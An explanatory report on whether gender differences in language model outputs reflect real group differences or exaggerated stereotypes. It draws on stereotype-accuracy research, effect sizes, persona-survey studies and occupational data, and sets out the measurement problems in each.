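# Do Gender Differences in Language Model Outputs Reflect Model Bias or Real Differences Between Groups?

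## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers have found that the models often describe, imitate, judge and advise women and men differently, but they disagree about why. Psychologists have measured some differences between women and men, so a model whose answers differ by gender may be reflecting a real difference, exaggerating one, or repeating a stereotype. A stereotype is a belief about what women or men are like, and it can be accurate, exaggerated or false. A *gender gap in outputs* is any systematic difference between what a model produces for or about women and what it produces for or about men, whatever the cause.

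In a hypothetical case, a company asks a model to rate two strangers' anxiety on a scale from 0 to 100. The company tells it only that one is a woman and the other a man. The model gives the woman 62 and the man 50.

The rating is a mistake if women and men are equally anxious on average, or if their averages lie 4 points apart rather than 12. If the averages do lie 12 points apart, the rating is a fair summary of the two groups but still a poor guide to either stranger. Whether it wrongs the woman depends on how it is used. A company that turns her down for a stressful job because of that 62 has held her to an average she may not share, whether or not the average was right.

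### Where a gap can appear

*Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) sorts gender in text by conversational role: the person someone speaks about, the person someone speaks to, and the person someone speaks as. The same division is useful for chatbots because each role calls for a different comparison with people.

The anxiety rating, which concerns a person the model describes, resembles a real experiment. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) told six models that they had decided to hire "Candidate A" and gave only the candidate's sex. They then asked the models to rate the candidate on the 100 statements of the HEXACO-100, a standard personality questionnaire that covers anxiety and other traits. The natural comparison is between the gap in the models' ratings of female and male candidates and the gap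 between women and men on those traits.

A gap can also appear when a *persona prompt* tells the model to answer as a given kind of person, such as a 40-year-old woman. Some social scientists collect such answers into a *silicon sample* that stands in for human respondents. Here a gap may be what the researcher wants, because if real women and men answer a question differently, a model that gives the same answer in both roles has failed at the task. In *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), models filled in a questionnaire on beliefs about gender and sex diversity 5,750 times each, half the time as women and half as men, and there was almost no difference between the two sets of answers. Whether that result is accurate depends on whether human women and men also agree on those items. Adding a persona also doesn't reliably bring answers closer to those of real people. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026),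 in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared two models' answers with Americans' answers to the World Values Survey. They found that personas built from several attributes brought no clear overall improvement in the match and in many cases made it worse.

Then there is the user. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four models for advice on job negotiations for candidates with identical qualifications, changing only first names and pronouns. All four models proposed higher salary targets for the men. They also put parental leave and remote work higher on the women's list, and stock options and relocation help higher on the men's. A user need not even state a gender. According to *It's How You Ask* (2026), prompts written in a style more common among women, with hedges such as "I think",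 tag questions and "we", drew shorter, simpler and less formal replies. (That comparison changes the wording along with the implied gender, so the models may simply be matching the user's style.)

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), calls fairness to the user "first-person" and fairness to people whom a system ranks or judges "third-person". It gives one argument against tailoring answers to a user's apparent gender, that a name does not reliably reveal who someone is, and one in favor, that a tailored answer may serve the average user better in some contexts. Group averages are least relevant when users ask for advice about their own situation, since a woman who asks what salary to request is not asking what women usually request.

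### Two meanings of bias

People use "bias" for two things, either of which can occur without the other. Birhane's encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias* (2026) covers both in one phrase: "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" performance or outcomes. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) distinguishes error bias, a mismatch between a model and the thing it represents, from inequality bias, a difference in how a system treats members of different groups. In this report, *statistical bias* means the departure of an output from a measured fact, and *unequal treatment* means a different output for two cases that differ only in gender.

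Suppose women's average really is 4 points higher than men's. A model that rates both strangers 50 treats them equally but misstates the group difference, while one that rates the woman 54 and the man 50 gets the difference right but treats them unequally. When the groups do differ and the prompt gives only gender, no pair of ratings avoids both problems, so whether the model is biased depends on which kind of bias is meant. The conflict eases once the prompt contains *individuating information*, meaning facts about the particular person, such as a calm record in a stressful job. The more these facts settle the rating, the less the group average adds.

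Showing that an output is biased in either sense does not settle whether it is wrong. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define algorithmic bias neutrally, as systematic deviation from a standard that may be statistical, moral or legal. On their account, a statistically biased output can be morally harmless and an unbiased one unacceptable. Unequal treatment does not settle the question either. Waters and Honenberger describe a financial questionnaire that is worse because it treats everyone alike, asking even United States citizens about their green card status. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of airport screening, where fairness seems to mean scanning every bag even though passengers do not all pose the same risk.

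### Two kinds of human data

A researcher who wants to know whether a model's gap is "realistic" needs human data to set beside it, and human data comes in two kinds that are easy to confuse. Some of it records what women and men are like: their ages, their jobs, their scores on a test. Some of it records how other people perceive or treat them. Only data on what women and men are like can show a real *group difference*, meaning a measured difference between the two distributions, whatever its cause. ("Real" does not mean inborn. A difference that upbringing or discrimination produced is just as real in this sense.)

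Hiring experiments illustrate the distinction. Eloundou and colleagues cite a well-known one in which fictitious applications with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly Black-sounding names. Because the applicants did not exist, the gap reflects employers' treatment of the names rather than any real difference between applicants.

This mistake is easier to make with gender. Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each of 25 employment terms with the traditional role of breadwinner or caregiver. The more strongly people linked a term to caregiving, the more the models prioritised it for women over men (a rank correlation of 0.71 in size, where 1 would be perfect agreement). This is strong evidence that the models reproduce a common view of gender roles, but the study didn't ask job candidates what they want from an employer,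 so it provides no evidence about what women and men in that position want.

Sometimes researchers have data on both what people believe about a group difference and whether it exists. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, studied age because census data can show whether a real difference exists. United States census figures show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. When the researchers had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men. Participants who thought of an occupation as mostly female also guessed that its workers were about two years younger. These two figures measure slightly different things, but they point in the same direction, and a researcher who had only the participants' guesses might have called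 the model well calibrated. The model is wrong when compared with the census, so its agreement with people's beliefs does not show that it is accurate.

The distinction is less clear for personality, since most of the facts come from people describing themselves. Choi and colleagues compare a model's ratings of an anonymous stranger with human self-reports on the same questionnaire, but warn that the two do not measure the same psychological phenomenon. They compare only the size of the gender differences.

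### Cohen's d and the overlap between groups

To compare gaps across different scales, researchers use *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group means divided by the typical spread within the groups. The version in Choi and colleagues is

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{women}} - M_{\text{men}}}{(SD_{\text{women}} + SD_{\text{men}})/2}$$

where *M* is a group's mean and *SD* its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If women average 54 on the anxiety scale, men average 50 and the standard deviation in each group is 20, then *d* = 4/20 = 0.2. In this formula a positive *d* means that women score higher. Many psychologists subtract the other way round, so a bare "*d* = 0.2" is no use until one knows the direction.

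If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, *d* determines how much the curves overlap. The shared area is 2Φ(−*d*/2) for a positive *d*, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. The labels in the table come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen. The overlaps at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 match those in W. W. Norton's textbook page *Methods Used to Study Sex/Gender Similarities and Differences*. The figure for height comes from the Association for Psychological Science's *Janet Shibley Hyde Sinks Stereotypes With Data*.

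| *d* | Usual label | Overlap of the two curves | Chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | small | 92% | 56% |
| 0.5 | medium | 80% | 64% |
| 0.8 | large | 69% | 71% |
| 2.0 | (height, men taller) | 32% | 92% |

So even when psychologists call a difference large, the two curves still mostly overlap. At *d* = 0.2, a randomly chosen woman would be more anxious than a randomly chosen man 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

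A *meta-analysis* statistically combines many studies of the same difference. It produces an average effect size, often a weighted average of *d*, and a measure of how much the results vary between studies. This average can serve as a *human baseline*, the human figure that a researcher compares with a model's gap.

The denominator of *d* can make a model's gap look misleadingly large. In human data it measures the spread across people, but for a model it usually measures the spread across repeated runs of the same prompt. Choi and colleagues, for example, ran each combination of model, language and sex 400 times. If a model answers almost identically every time, the spread is tiny, which inflates *d*. The same invented gap of 12 points gives *d* = 0.6 with a human standard deviation of 20, but *d* = 2.4 with a run-to-run standard deviation of 5, so the gap in raw points is worth checking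 as well.

### From the world to the text to the model

A model learns about women and men from text. In the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of writing, and it picks up whatever regularities help, including which words tend to appear near "she" and which near "he". Developers then *fine-tune* it into an assistant by training it on example answers and then, usually, applying reinforcement learning, which rewards the kinds of answer that people (or models standing in for them) rate highly. Fine-tuning can change a gender gap substantially. Eloundou and colleagues show how a version of GPT-4o-mini from before reinforcement learning answered the question "What is 44:4". Its reply mentioned infants for a user named Melissa, and chromosomes and genetic algorithms for a user named Anthony. The finished model's reply to both was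 that 44 divided by 4 equals 11. The researchers caution against drawing conclusions from a single pair of replies, but across their tests the finished models showed roughly 3 to 12 times less gender bias than the earlier versions.

There are thus three gaps to keep track of: the real gap *R* between women and men, the gap *T* in the text, and the gap *M* in the model's output. They stand in a simple relation:

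$$M - R = (T - R) + (M - T)$$

The *T* cancels, so this holds whatever the numbers are. It shows what somebody would have to measure, though it explains nothing by itself. *T* − *R* is the distortion already present in the writing. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, call this kind of mismatch between training data and the world as it is "statistical bias", and add that accurate data may still record objectionable social structures. *M* − *T* is what training adds or removes. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), an early study of systems that label images, measured bias amplification this way, by comparing a system's output with its training data rather than with the world.

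The model described earlier rated the woman 12 points higher. Each row below shows one way that gap could have arisen, measured in points on the anxiety scale.

| What happened | *R* | *T* | *T* − *R* | *M* − *T* | *M* − *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text is accurate, model copies it | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text exaggerates, model copies it | 4 | 12 | +8 | 0 | +8 |
| Text is accurate, model exaggerates | 4 | 4 | 0 | +8 | +8 |
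| Text exaggerates, model tones it down | 12 | 20 | +8 | −8 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the 12 cannot tell these cases apart. A good human baseline supplies *R*, which shows whether the model is off but not where an error of 8 points came from. It also does not distinguish the faithful copy from the last row, where two errors happen to cancel and the next round of fine-tuning could easily upset the balance. To find the source of an error or detect errors that cancel, someone has to measure the training text, which the developers of most leading models do not publish.

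OLMo, an open model, is an exception because its developers released its training text. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared women's share of 220 occupations in United States labour statistics, in that text and in the model's output. The text under-represented women relative to the labour statistics, and only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Before fine-tuning, the model widened that gap slightly. Fine-tuning raised women's share, and the version with the most fine-tuning over-represented women in most occupations. For OLMo, then, the two terms had the same sign before fine-tuning and opposite signs after it.

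A summary score can also mislead. Thaler and colleagues calculated how far each source departs, on average, from an even split between women and men. The text and the most fine-tuned version both scored 0.25, and the base model scored 0.35, even though the text shows too few women and the most fine-tuned version mostly shows too many. The subtraction is also rough, because the researchers measured the text by counting gendered words in sentences that mention an occupation, and the models by classifying whole generated passages. They also had to give the base model unfinished sentences and the fine-tuned versions questions, so some of the shift they attribute to fine-tuning may come from the change of prompt.

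## The view that models report real differences

A model may answer differently about women and men because women and men differ. On this view, people notice real differences and write about them, and a model that learns to predict their writing learns the differences too. If neither the writing nor the training distorts them much, readers can learn something true about women and men from the model's output.

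The argument combines two claims from different fields. Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt (2018), in *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy*, argue that people's beliefs about groups tend to be accurate. Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025), in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, presume that a model can reproduce differences between nations because human writing contains those differences.

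Jussim and colleagues object that psychologists called stereotypes inaccurate for about 70 years with hardly any data. They argue that a researcher who wants to know whether a belief is accurate has to measure the belief, measure the group difference and compare the two. By the same standard, somebody who calls a chatbot's gender gap biased or realistic without a human baseline has skipped the last two steps. Jussim and colleagues add that social scientists already accept a version of the argument when they recommend "cultural competence" in health care and education, on the grounds that knowing something about a person's group can help in understanding the person.

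Beliefs about women and men could reflect reality because people see every day what women and men do. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) describes a multinational study with data from 30 years apart. The researchers found that beliefs about the two sexes follow the roles women and men typically occupy at home and at work. Beliefs also seem to change when roles do. Recent American respondents attributed competence to women more often than to men, and the psychologist Alice Eagly, quoted by the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, thinks the likely reason is women's growing employment and education.

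Eagly's explanation also exposes a weak point, because she argues that people infer traits from the roles they observe. Someone who correctly sees that most nurses are women may still be wrong to conclude that women are more caring.

### How accurate people's beliefs about gender are

In "The kernel of truth in gender stereotypes" (*Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*), Eagly and Judith Hall reviewed 57 studies on the accuracy of gender stereotypes, from 27 papers published between 1975 and 2021. Participants, from college students to members of the general public, had estimated gender differences in areas such as occupations, personality, cognitive skills and attitudes. The researchers compared these estimates with census data, university records, large surveys and self-reports. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) summarises the review in *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude*.

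People correctly identified which sex scored higher in about 85% of 673 comparisons. Guessing would give 50%.

Forty-one of the studies also provided a *sensitivity correlation*, which measures whether people expect large differences on the attributes that actually show them. The mean correlation was .77 when Eagly and Hall used the average belief of all the participants in a study, and .54 when they used individual participants' beliefs. The average is more accurate because it cancels many individual errors. This helps the argument that models report real differences, since a model learns from a vast number of writers and might therefore reflect their average belief more than any one writer's.

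However, people systematically underestimated gender differences in cognitive abilities, occupations and academic performance, and overestimated them in personality, behaviour and social attitudes. Personality and attitudes are common subjects of persona studies, so a model that faithfully copied popular belief would tend to exaggerate the differences that these studies often examine.

Swim (1994), in *Perceived Versus Meta-Analytic Effect Sizes*, compared people's beliefs about gender differences with the results of meta-analyses. In one experiment she calculated the effect sizes implied by participants' estimates of the averages and variability among women and men. In another she asked them how large the differences were. Participants were more likely to be accurate or to underestimate the differences than to overestimate them. *Tears or Fears?*, a study of gender and film preferences that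 reviews this research, reports that Swim covered 17 characteristics and found overestimates only for aggression and verbal abilities. The overestimate for aggression fits Eagly and Hall's pattern, but the one for verbal abilities doesn't. Swim also found that the method of asking affected how accurate people appeared, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one figure.

Jussim and colleagues report similar figures for beliefs about race, ethnicity and sex in the United States and Canada. Shared beliefs correlate with the facts at .70 or higher on average and individual beliefs at above .40, and errors are no more likely to exaggerate a difference than to understate it. In *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, Jussim points out that fewer than 5% of effects in social psychology exceed a correlation of .50, while nearly all the correlations for shared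 beliefs do. This comparison somewhat favors stereotype accuracy, because averaging over participants removes noise that most effects in social psychology still contain.

He accepts that some stereotypes are inaccurate. Beliefs about Democrats and Republicans usually get the direction right but often exaggerate the difference by half a standard deviation or more. Beliefs about the personalities of different nations are almost completely inaccurate when researchers compare them with standard personality tests. Some beliefs about gender are wrong too. *Tears or Fears?* cites a study in which university students thought men got better grades in "masculine" majors, when women did.

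### What a high correlation leaves open

A correlation of .77 is high, but it shows only that people tend to expect larger differences where the differences really are larger. It would be the same if they exaggerated every difference threefold.

Suppose six traits have measured differences of *d* = 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, where a positive number means women score higher. The table gives three invented sets of beliefs about these differences.

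| Beliefs about the six traits | Correlation with the measured differences | Average error in *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Every difference three times too large | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Every difference half its true size | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Right direction, but always a difference of 0.5 | .93 | 0.17 |

The last row shows that someone who knows which sex scores higher, but nothing about the size of the differences, would still reach .93, because the list contains differences in both directions. Eagly and Hall checked for this by analysing magnitudes alone, and accuracy fell only slightly, so people do know something about relative size. But that check would not detect the threefold exaggeration either.

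*Of Time Gals and Mega Men*, for example, compared the video game genres that women and men said they liked with those that other participants presumed they liked. For 16 of 17 genres, participants correctly presumed which gender liked the genre more. The exception was platform games, which women liked more but participants thought of as male. When the researchers instead classified each genre as male, female or neutral, counting differences smaller than *d* = 0.2 as neutral, the presumptions were right for 13 genres.

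Other studies measure the size of the error directly by subtracting the true value from the believed one, but researchers must then decide how much error to allow. Jussim proposes counting a belief as accurate if it falls within a quarter of a standard deviation of the truth, and concedes that the cut-off is arbitrary. It may be reasonable for a group's average, but it is too loose for most gender differences. If the real difference is 0.2 standard deviations, any estimate from −0.05 to 0.45 counts as accurate, including zero and double the real difference.

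What people estimate also differs from what they write. The psychologists Bian and Cimpian separate statistical beliefs, such as "fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", from generic ones, such as "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus". People accept the generic sentence even though it is false of nearly every mosquito, and they reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are. When people meet an unfamiliar generic claim, most assume it holds for more than 90% of the category. If stereotypes are generic beliefs, accurate numerical estimates don't show that the stereotypes are correct.

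Jussim replies that Bian and Cimpian offer no data on how many stereotypes are generic. He says people must have some grasp of the statistics, because their estimates are plainly related to the facts. This is a good defense of people's estimates, but it helps the argument about models less. Participants in accuracy studies give numbers because researchers ask for them. A model learns from ordinary sentences, and a sentence like "women worry more than men" gives the direction of a difference but not its size. Written descriptions may also move further from what people observed as they are repeated. *Many mickles make a muckle* (Dallimore et al., 2024) found that descriptions of women and men grew more stereotypical as they passed from one person's memory to the next.

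Accuracy also tends to fall with each step between reality and a model's output. Jussim and colleagues describe a model of judgement in which three successive correlations of .8 produce a correlation of .8³ = .51 between the judgement and the truth. The same arithmetic can be applied to language models. Shared beliefs correlate with reality at .77. If writing correlates with those beliefs at .8, and outputs with writing at .8 (both figures are invented), outputs correlate with reality at about .49. This assumes that writing reflects reality only through shared beliefs, and outputs only through writing. Some writing, such as census reports and psychology papers, does not rely on popular beliefs, and a model that has learned from it could be more accurate than those beliefs.

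### What the experiments with models add

In August 2023, Niszczota and colleagues told GPT-4 to play an adult from either the United States or South Korea and answer a ten-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. It did this 1,000 times for each country. Real South Koreans had scored lower than Americans on all five traits (with neuroticism scored as its opposite, emotional stability), and GPT-4 also scored lower on all five when playing a South Korean.

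The gaps match in direction but differ greatly in size. The table shows how far Americans scored above Koreans, in raw points on a scale from 2 to 14 and as Cohen's *d*.

| Trait | People, points | GPT-4, points | People, *d* | GPT-4, *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
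| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

GPT-4 exaggerated four of the five differences when measured by *d*, but understated four of the five when measured in points. Its answers varied much less than people's did (standard deviations of 0.74 to 1.55, against 2.07 to 2.90 in the human samples), which inflates *d*. The raw gaps shrank because GPT-4 rated everyone too favourably, and Koreans more so (by 1.70 points on average, compared with 1.11 for Americans). Niszczota and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback inflated the scores. If something similar happens with gender, fine-tuning could suppress real differences as well as invented ones.

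Five matches out of five is also weaker evidence than it sounds. All the human differences point the same way, so a single tendency to give lower scores in the Korean condition would be enough to match them all. The main comparison also changed language along with nationality, since the American persona answered in English and the Korean persona in Korean. When both personas answered in the same language, the gap in conscientiousness fell from 1.00 points to 0.14 in either language, and the gap in agreeableness reversed in Korean. So a good part of the result came from the language of the questionnaire rather than the persona's nationality.

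Niszczota and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 might be repeating national stereotypes rather than reflecting national differences. They respond that national stereotypes are mostly inaccurate, so repeating them would not have reproduced the human pattern. This argument is reasonable, though the problem with the five matches weakens it. They also predict that if models do rely on stereotypes, they should be more accurate where the stereotypes are more accurate, and they give gender as an example. The example is sensible because research across 26 nations found that shared beliefs about gender and personality closely matched measured differences. Their experiment did not test this prediction for gender because its personas had none.

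Even if the prediction proved right, it would show that models reproduce people's beliefs, some of which are accurate, rather than the facts themselves. The two explanations predict different outputs only where the belief is false, as with grades in masculine majors. Guilbeault and colleagues examined such a case, the ages of working women and men, and ChatGPT's output matched the belief rather than the census.

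Model outputs also look lifelike in moral judgement. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four models 500 personas that combined gender with age, country, class, politics and personality. The personas judged 131 quarrels from an online forum. Human raters had split evenly over who was to blame in each one. Female personas put more weight on care and blamed the narrator of the quarrel less, while male personas put more weight on authority.

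Liu and colleagues write that their results mirror findings from psychology, but they give no human figure for gender. They discuss human research on moral judgement for age, politics and personality. Their only comparison for gender concerns confidence in persuasion, where earlier studies had often found men more confident. GPT-4o matched that pattern, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 showed the opposite.

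*Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations* (Niazi, Inam and Akhtar, 2020) cites earlier research that provides the missing comparison. In that research, women scored higher on care and men slightly higher on authority, so the personas had the direction right, at least for the populations studied. Among the 300 Pakistanis whom Niazi and colleagues questioned, only the difference in care was statistically significant. But people also tend to exaggerate these differences. The Pakistani women underestimated how much men cared about harm, which widened the gap they perceived. The personas' emphasis on care could therefore come from real differences between women and men or from people's beliefs about those differences.

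The prompt makes the size of the gap even harder to interpret. It instructed each persona to let its judgement reflect *every* aspect of its identity, including gender. A model that follows this instruction has to let gender affect its judgement, even in a quarrel where gender would make no difference to a real person.

### From an accurate average to one person

Men and women overlap so much on most psychological traits that even an exact estimate of the average difference does very little to improve a model's judgment of a particular woman.

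On the anxiety scale, women average 54 and men average 50, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. A model that ignores gender and guesses 52 for everybody is typically off by 20.1 points, compared with 20.0 for a model that guesses 54 for women and 50 for men. (These are root-mean-square errors, which count large misses more heavily.) Across individuals, the correlation between gender and anxiety is only about .10. The correlation across traits could still be a perfect 1.00, because it measures whether people know which group differences are large, not how well gender predicts an individual's score.

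Here the size of the believed gap becomes important again. Let *R* be the real gap and *g* the gap that the model uses, so that it guesses *g*/2 above the overall average for a woman and *g*/2 below it for a man. With equal numbers of women and men, and a standard deviation of σ in each group, the average squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{(g - R)^2}{4}$$

A model that ignores gender has *g* = 0, so using gender improves the guesses only if *g* has the right direction and is less than twice *R*. If the real gap is 4 points, a model that uses a gap of 12 and guesses 58 for women and 46 for men is typically off by 20.4 points, which is worse than ignoring gender. A belief can be among the 85% with the right direction and contribute to a high correlation, but still make judgements of individuals less accurate.

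Jussim and colleagues argue from Bayes's theorem, the rule for combining prior knowledge with new evidence, that an accurate stereotype can improve a judgement about a person unless information about that person already settles it.

They say that existing studies of whether this works in practice mostly support using the stereotype, but are too few for a strong conclusion. In one study they cite, participants judged whether men were gay or straight, and conservatives relied on stereotypes more than liberals did. The conservatives were more accurate than the liberals about men who fitted the stereotype, but less accurate about men who didn't.

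## The view that models exaggerate or invent differences

Others agree that models learn about women and men from what people write, but argue that this writing doesn't represent the population accurately. People record their beliefs as well as what they have seen, and they favor striking cases because ordinary ones are less interesting to read about. Training can then distort the result further. A model may therefore exaggerate a real gender difference or produce one where none exists, as when ChatGPT portrayed working women as younger than working men.

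Writers can make a small difference between the sexes look large without being prejudiced or even badly informed. Kara-Yakoubian reports that people usually know which sex scores higher on a trait, but their writing can still exaggerate how much higher.

### How a small difference becomes a large impression

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, trace exaggeration to memory. They assume that people who think about a group first recall the types of person that distinguish it from some comparison group, even when those types are rare in both. They call this quality representativeness and measure it with a ratio:

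$$\text{representativeness of type } t = \frac{\Pr(t \mid G)}{\Pr(t \mid {-G})}$$

The numerator is the share of group *G* who are of type *t*, and the denominator is the same share in the comparison group. The more a type's ratio exceeds that of other types, the more people overestimate how common that type is in *G*. For example, Americans think of Florida's residents as elderly, although only about 17% of them are. The largest age bracket in Florida is 19 to 44, but the state differs most from the rest of the country in its share of people over 65.

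The same thing can happen with a modest gender difference. Suppose men average 50 on the anxiety scale and women 56, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group, so *d* = 0.3.

| Score above | Share of men | Share of women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 62% | 1.2 |
| 70 | 16% | 24% | 1.5 |
| 90 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 2.0 |

Women are about twice as common as men among people who score above 90, which is two standard deviations above the men's average. Someone who pictures "very anxious people" will mostly picture women, even though more than 95% of women score below 90.

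Bordalo and colleagues also give formulas for the distortion. In one of them, people multiply the true share of each type by its ratio raised to a power θ, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. For two bell curves of equal width, the believed difference comes out as

$$d_{\text{believed}} = (1 + 2\theta)\,d$$

because each group's imagined average moves away from the other's by θ times the real gap. If θ is 0.5, people believe in a difference of 0.6 where the real one is 0.3. If θ is 1, they triple every difference, an error that the high correlations in accuracy studies would not reveal.

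The evidence for Bordalo and colleagues' model of stereotypes is better in politics than in gender. In a laboratory experiment, when researchers changed only the comparison group shown beside a group of everyday objects, participants' judgements of the objects moved towards whatever had become distinctive. In survey data, Americans exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans, and how much they exaggerated depended on how representative the positions were. For gender, Bordalo and colleagues report mixed findings, with some studies showing roughly accurate beliefs and others showing exaggeration or underestimation. These findings don't fit well with the model's prediction that people exaggerate whenever two groups differ by a simple shift in their averages. Bordalo and colleagues accept that other things also affect recall, such as how often or how recently people have met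 a type.

### What people write down and pass on

People may exaggerate only some differences. In *Exaggerating Accessible Differences*, Eyal and Epley (2017) proposed that these are the ones that come to mind most easily. Their pretest confirmed that the parts of a stereotype that come to mind most easily are attributes on which people think the groups differ. They then tested the familiar belief that women are more socially sensitive than men. In the first experiment, this belief had some truth in it but significantly exaggerated the real difference. People exaggerated less in the second experiment, which asked about attributes that come to mind less easily, and in the third, which asked about individual women and men.

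Their explanation is regression to the mean. People overestimate some differences and underestimate others, and the differences they believe to be largest tend to be ones they overestimate. Suppose the real difference is 0.3 on each of ten traits, and people's beliefs about the ten differences average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest of the ten beliefs will typically be about 0.6, twice the real difference.

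This could explain how people with accurate beliefs produce distorted text. In an accuracy study, researchers give participants a list of traits, including some they may never have thought of as male or female, whereas a novelist or columnist writes about whichever difference comes to mind. People could be accurate across a whole questionnaire and still write mostly about the differences they exaggerate. This is an inference, because neither Eyal and Epley nor Bordalo and colleagues measured what people write. Striking cases can also work against a stereotype, since reporters have more reason to mention that a firefighter is a woman than that one is a man.

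Retelling may add to the distortion. Earlier studies had found that stories drift towards gender stereotypes as they pass from person to person, but storytellers may simply be giving their audience what it expects. *Many mickles make a muckle* isolated the effect of memory by giving participants no audience. Students learned six personality traits for each of 16 faces, half of them women's and half men's, and then tried to recall which traits went with which face. Without their knowledge, each student's answers became the next student's study material, in chains of four. At the start, the women's faces as a group had exactly the same traits as the men's.

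The first experiment gave only weak support. Traits that fitted the stereotype rose from 31% of the students' choices in the first generation to 39% in the fourth, but traits that contradicted it made up 36% in both, so the two hardly differed at the end. In the second experiment, the researchers described the faces as members of a "community outreach team" or a "social resources team", names that people associate with feminine traits. The fourth generation then chose fitting traits 41% of the time and contradictory ones 29% of the time. A masculine job setting also strengthened the effect. A single-gender setting weakened it, which fits the idea that people remember contrasts between groups.

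A stereotype that was absent from the starting material returned after the material had passed through only four students' memories. But the students were learning invented facts about strangers, which they could not check. People who write about women and men also meet them every day, which should slow the drift toward stereotypes.

### Occupations as a test case

Occupations allow a firmer test than personality because the United States Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes women's share of each one.

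*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) tested four models on sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late for the morning shift", asking who was late. "She" could refer to either person. The models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". They pointed out the ambiguity only 5% of the time. When added names settled the question, the models answered correctly in at least 97% of cases, even where the answer went against the stereotype.

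A model could produce much of this skew even if its information about nurses and doctors were accurate. Suppose 90% of nurses and 45% of doctors are women, and either person is equally likely to be late. Then there is a two-thirds chance that "she" is the nurse, but a model that always picks the more likely answer will pick the nurse every time, which exaggerates the difference.

Models also exaggerate gender differences between occupations when they invent people. For *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues had four models write more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. Occupations were far less mixed by gender in these profiles than they are in reality. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every profile the same gender, while GPT-4 did so for 99% of profiles and Gemini 2.5 for 89%.

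The models' uniform answers sometimes went against the stereotype. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model gave most of the jobs to the sex that is in the minority in the real workforce, and 20 of those reversals favoured women. For example, women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Men earn more than women in most of the occupations where the researchers could compare their pay, with a median gap of $7,592 a year, but in three of the four models the median gap was zero. Because the models gave each job a standard worker on a standard salary, they exaggerated some gender differences and removed or reversed others, depending on the job and on what the researchers measured.

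The surplus of women is clearer in stories. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, and inferred the character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only 5. Every model wrote fewer men than labour statistics would suggest, by 14 to 29 percentage points on average.

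Yet the order of the occupations, from most female to most male, stayed largely conventional. Raising the share of women across all occupations can leave that order intact. For example, tripling the odds that a character is a woman raises the share of women from 5% to 14% in one job, from 50% to 75% in another, and from 90% to 96% in a third. This widens the real gap between men and women in jobs that women dominate, but in jobs that men dominate it narrows the gap, or reverses it if women become the majority.

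### Whether models follow the stereotype or the workforce

Chen and colleagues also compared each model's ranking of occupations with the labour data and with ratings from 2003 of how strongly people associated each job with men or women. For all ten models, the ranking agreed more closely with the ratings. This is the most direct evidence that models reproduce beliefs rather than facts, but for some models the margin is slim. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of occupations two rankings put in the same order. GPT-4o's ranking scored 0.57 against the ratings and 0.54 against the labour data. Ignoring ties, that means it put 78% of pairs in the same order as the ratings and 77% in the same order as the labour data. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 73% and 67%.

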